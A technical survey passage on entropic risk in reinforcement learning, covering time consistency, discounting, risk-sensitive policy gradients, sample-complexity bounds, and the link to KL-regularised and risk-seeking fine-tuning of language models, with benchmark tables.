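*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) defines a plan as time-consistent if a decision-maker who solves the problem again after seeing some outcomes still finds the rest of the plan optimal. Optimal plans under undiscounted entropic risk are time-consistent because past costs multiply the expected exponential cost of every remaining plan by the same factor, which does not change the plans' ranking.

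CVaR applied to the total cost can fail this test. At α = 0.3, the highway has a CVaR of 3.33 if the driver plans to wait in a jam and 3.67 if the driver plans to take the detour, so the driver sets out intending to wait. Once in the jam, the worst 30% of waits have a cost of 8 and the detour has a cost of 6, so the driver changes plans, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Applying CVaR separately at each step avoids such reversals, but the result can differ from the CVaR of the whole trajectory. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) describes a journey whose CVaR at α = 0.5 is 18 when calculated once and 21 when calculated in two stages. The entropic risk is the same either way.

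This property is rare. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) consider objectives that average an increasing function of the total reward. They prove that, without discounting, dynamic programming (the backward calculation used above) can exactly optimise only those where the function is linear or exponential. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports the related result that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the loss distribution and ignore no possible loss, only the entropic risk with a constant t is time-consistent.

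#### Discounting

Many reinforcement-learning problems have no fixed end, so researchers multiply the cost k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. For entropic risk of order t, the exponent for future costs is then t × γ × (remaining discounted cost), so the next state's value must be computed at order γt, the following state's at γ²t, and so on. Risk aversion therefore decreases for costs further in the future, and the best action in a given state can depend on how many steps have passed.

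Osogami gives an example with γ = 0.92 per year and t = 0.001 per dollar. The first option has a 30% chance of having to pay $1,000 in one year, and the second has a 10% chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years. Today the second option has the lower entropic risk, 367 against 373. Just before the $1,000 payment would be due, with no new information, the second option's risk is 425 and the first's is 416, so a decision-maker who recalculates with the same t now prefers the first.

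To remedy this, Porteus proposed in 1975 to keep the order fixed and use the same V on both sides of the discounted recursion. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) develops learning algorithms for this version. The policy is consistent over time, but it no longer minimises the entropic risk of the total discounted cost. Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for a policy that does not change over time, the new value is an upper bound on that risk.

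In their example, γ is 0.9 and a risky action gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1% chance of leading permanently to a state with a reward of −10 per step. A safe action gives no reward. Under ordinary training, the risky action has the higher value, 0.92 against 0.83. In the fixed-order recursion at t = 0.1, the adversary raises the 1% to 99.6%. The risky action's value falls to −47.6, so the safe action, with a value of zero, is better at every step. If the order shrank with the discount instead, the optimal plan would start with the safe action and switch to the risky one in fewer than 40 steps.

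### Policy gradients for exponential cost

When the environment's probabilities are unknown, a policy can learn from sampled trajectories. The gradient of a trajectory's probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The environment's own transition probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the policy π remains:

∇R_t = (1/t) × E[exp(t × C) × sum over steps of ∇log π(action | state)] / E[exp(t × C)]

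Noorani and colleagues use a version of this called risk-sensitive REINFORCE. It runs an episode, computes the remaining cost from each step, and changes the policy's parameters by

−(learning rate/t) × exp(t × remaining cost) × ∇log π(action | state)

Dropping the denominator changes the size of the steps but not the optimal policy. Ordinary REINFORCE uses the remaining cost in place of the exponential. With the exponential, every sampled action becomes less likely, but those followed by a high cost become much less likely. On the highway, if the driver always waits in a jam, 5% of trips have a total cost of 9, and at t = 1 those trips account for 98% of the total weight.

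Long trajectories make this concentration far worse. The earlier ratio κ = E[exp(2t × C)] / E[exp(t × C)]² measures how much the weighting reduces the effective sample size. If the costs at different steps are independent, the per-step ratios multiply, so κ grows exponentially with the number of steps when each step has the same cost distribution. For example, if each step's cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 2.0 and t = 1, κ is 1.93 for one step and about 720 for ten. A thousand ten-step trajectories then have an effective sample size of about 1.4.

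#### Learning a value function

Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to estimate future costs or rewards. Granados and Pacheco show that a critic for the exponentiated return tends to have exploding or vanishing gradients. Their method represents the logarithm instead, then normalises and clips the updates. On the pole-balancing task, the critic for the exponentiated return led to an optimal policy at one of four risk settings, while their method did so at all four. The task is deterministic, as they point out, so this result shows numerical stability and not better handling of risk.

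*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for long-run costs in processes that never end, the noise can have infinite variance even when the current estimate is exactly right. Its algorithm caps the exponential and gradually raises the cap during training.

In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) use the variational form to remove the logarithm, with a learned distribution q for the next state. The bound is exact only when q is the tilted distribution, but they train q to match the real transitions p. They acknowledge that once q equals p, the critic is doing ordinary value learning with an extra term for the entropy of the transitions. For a risk-averse agent, converting the critic's output back to reward units turns this term into a bonus for unpredictable transitions, which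 risk aversion should penalize.

#### How many samples any method needs

Better algorithms cannot remove the exponential growth in the number of episodes needed in the worst case. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study episodes with a fixed number of steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Finding a policy within a small ε of the best can take any algorithm on the order of exp(|t| × G)/ε² episodes, multiplied by the numbers of states, actions and steps, where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode. At |t| = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 22,000 for G = 20 and 485 million for G = 40.

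The hard case for a risk-averse learner is a rare failure, as it is in estimation from a fixed sample. Here the failure has a probability of about exp(−|t|H). Essakine and Vernade also give an algorithm that nearly matches the bound for small ε, so the bound's exponent is correct. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already proved an exponential lower bound on regret, the total performance lost while learning.

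With discounting and a fixed order, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that a simple method needs a number of samples proportional to exp(|t|/(1 − γ)). This exponent is half that of the best earlier guarantee, which reduces the exponential factor from 485 million to 22,000 at γ = 0.99 and |t| = 0.1.

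### The sign-reversed identity in language-model fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. For each prompt, the usual objective is to maximise

E_π[reward] − b × KL(π||π_ref)

over the policy π, where b is the penalty per unit of KL divergence. This is the variational form again, with the reward in place of the loss and b in place of 1/t. The maximum and the policy that reaches it are therefore

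b × log E_ref[exp(reward/b)], with π*(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(reward/b)

In robust training, an adversary chooses q to shift weight towards high losses, while the model is trained to lower them. In fine-tuning, q is the policy, and it shifts towards high rewards. If the loss is the negative of the reward, fine-tuning corresponds to the entropic risk of negative order t = −1/b, where q lowers the average loss. Noorani and colleagues state the identity for both signs of t.

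Suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With b = 1, the best policy gives them about 35%, 27% and 37%. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.02 and the penalty is 0.34, so the objective is 0.68, which equals log E_ref[exp(reward)].

The policy can in principle reach this optimum because it generates the entire response. In a conversation or a task with tools, the policy does not control what the user or tool returns, so the formula no longer gives the exact solution when those replies are random.

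The KL penalty does not make fine-tuning cautious about errors in the reward. If a response has a reference probability of 0.1% and a mistaken reward of 10, and every other response has a reward of zero, the best policy at b = 1 gives that response a probability of 96%.

### Risk-seeking training for reasoning

Recent work on language-model reasoning uses the exponential to favour high rewards, so its objective is risk-seeking. This makes sense when a program can check many attempts and keep the best, because a failed attempt wastes only computation.

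Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply entropic risk to mathematics problems in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The standard method, GRPO, samples several answers per problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version, RS-GRPO, maximises (1/|t|) log E[exp(|t| × reward)] for each problem.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this objective increases with the model's success rate on each problem, so the same answers remain best, but the emphasis between problems changes. At |t| = 2, raising the success rate by one percentage point increases the objective about four times as much on a problem the model solves 10% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time. As |t| grows, the gradient approaches the direction that maximises the logarithm of the success rate. *CurveRL* (2026) uses this link to place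 ordinary training and the MaxRL method in one entropic family, and argues that no member is best for every purpose.

Jiang and colleagues measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and training problems | GRPO: pass@1 | RS-GRPO: pass@1 | GRPO: pass@32 | RS-GRPO: pass@32 |
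|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

RS-GRPO improved pass@32 in every row without a meaningful loss in pass@1. A competing method designed for pass@k did better on pass@32 in the second row, at 51.0%, but its pass@1 was only 26.2%. With up to 1,024 attempts, however, two of the five models did no better after RS-GRPO than before any reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues recommend |t| = 2 because larger values raised the average reward more slowly, even though they helped the models solve more of the training problems at least once.

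In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single problem and keep only the best solution it finds. Their method, TTT-Discover, made 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps with the open model gpt-oss-120b, and cost about $500 per problem.

| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
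| GPU program on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Denoising single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The gains range from tiny to a halving of the running time. They can't all be attributed to the entropic objective, because TTT-Discover also has a new rule for choosing which earlier solution each attempt builds on.

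Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no constant order worked well across tasks. A large order made early training unstable, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were small. They therefore fix the KL divergence of the tilted weights and let the order adapt. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives the fixed divergence as log 2. At that value, each group of 64 attempts has an effective size of 32 by the entropy measure. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses the same rule to train a small model.

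Favouring the best attempts so far can also narrow the search too early. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large order may reduce exploration of promising directions that currently earn little reward, and adds a separate reward for curiosity.
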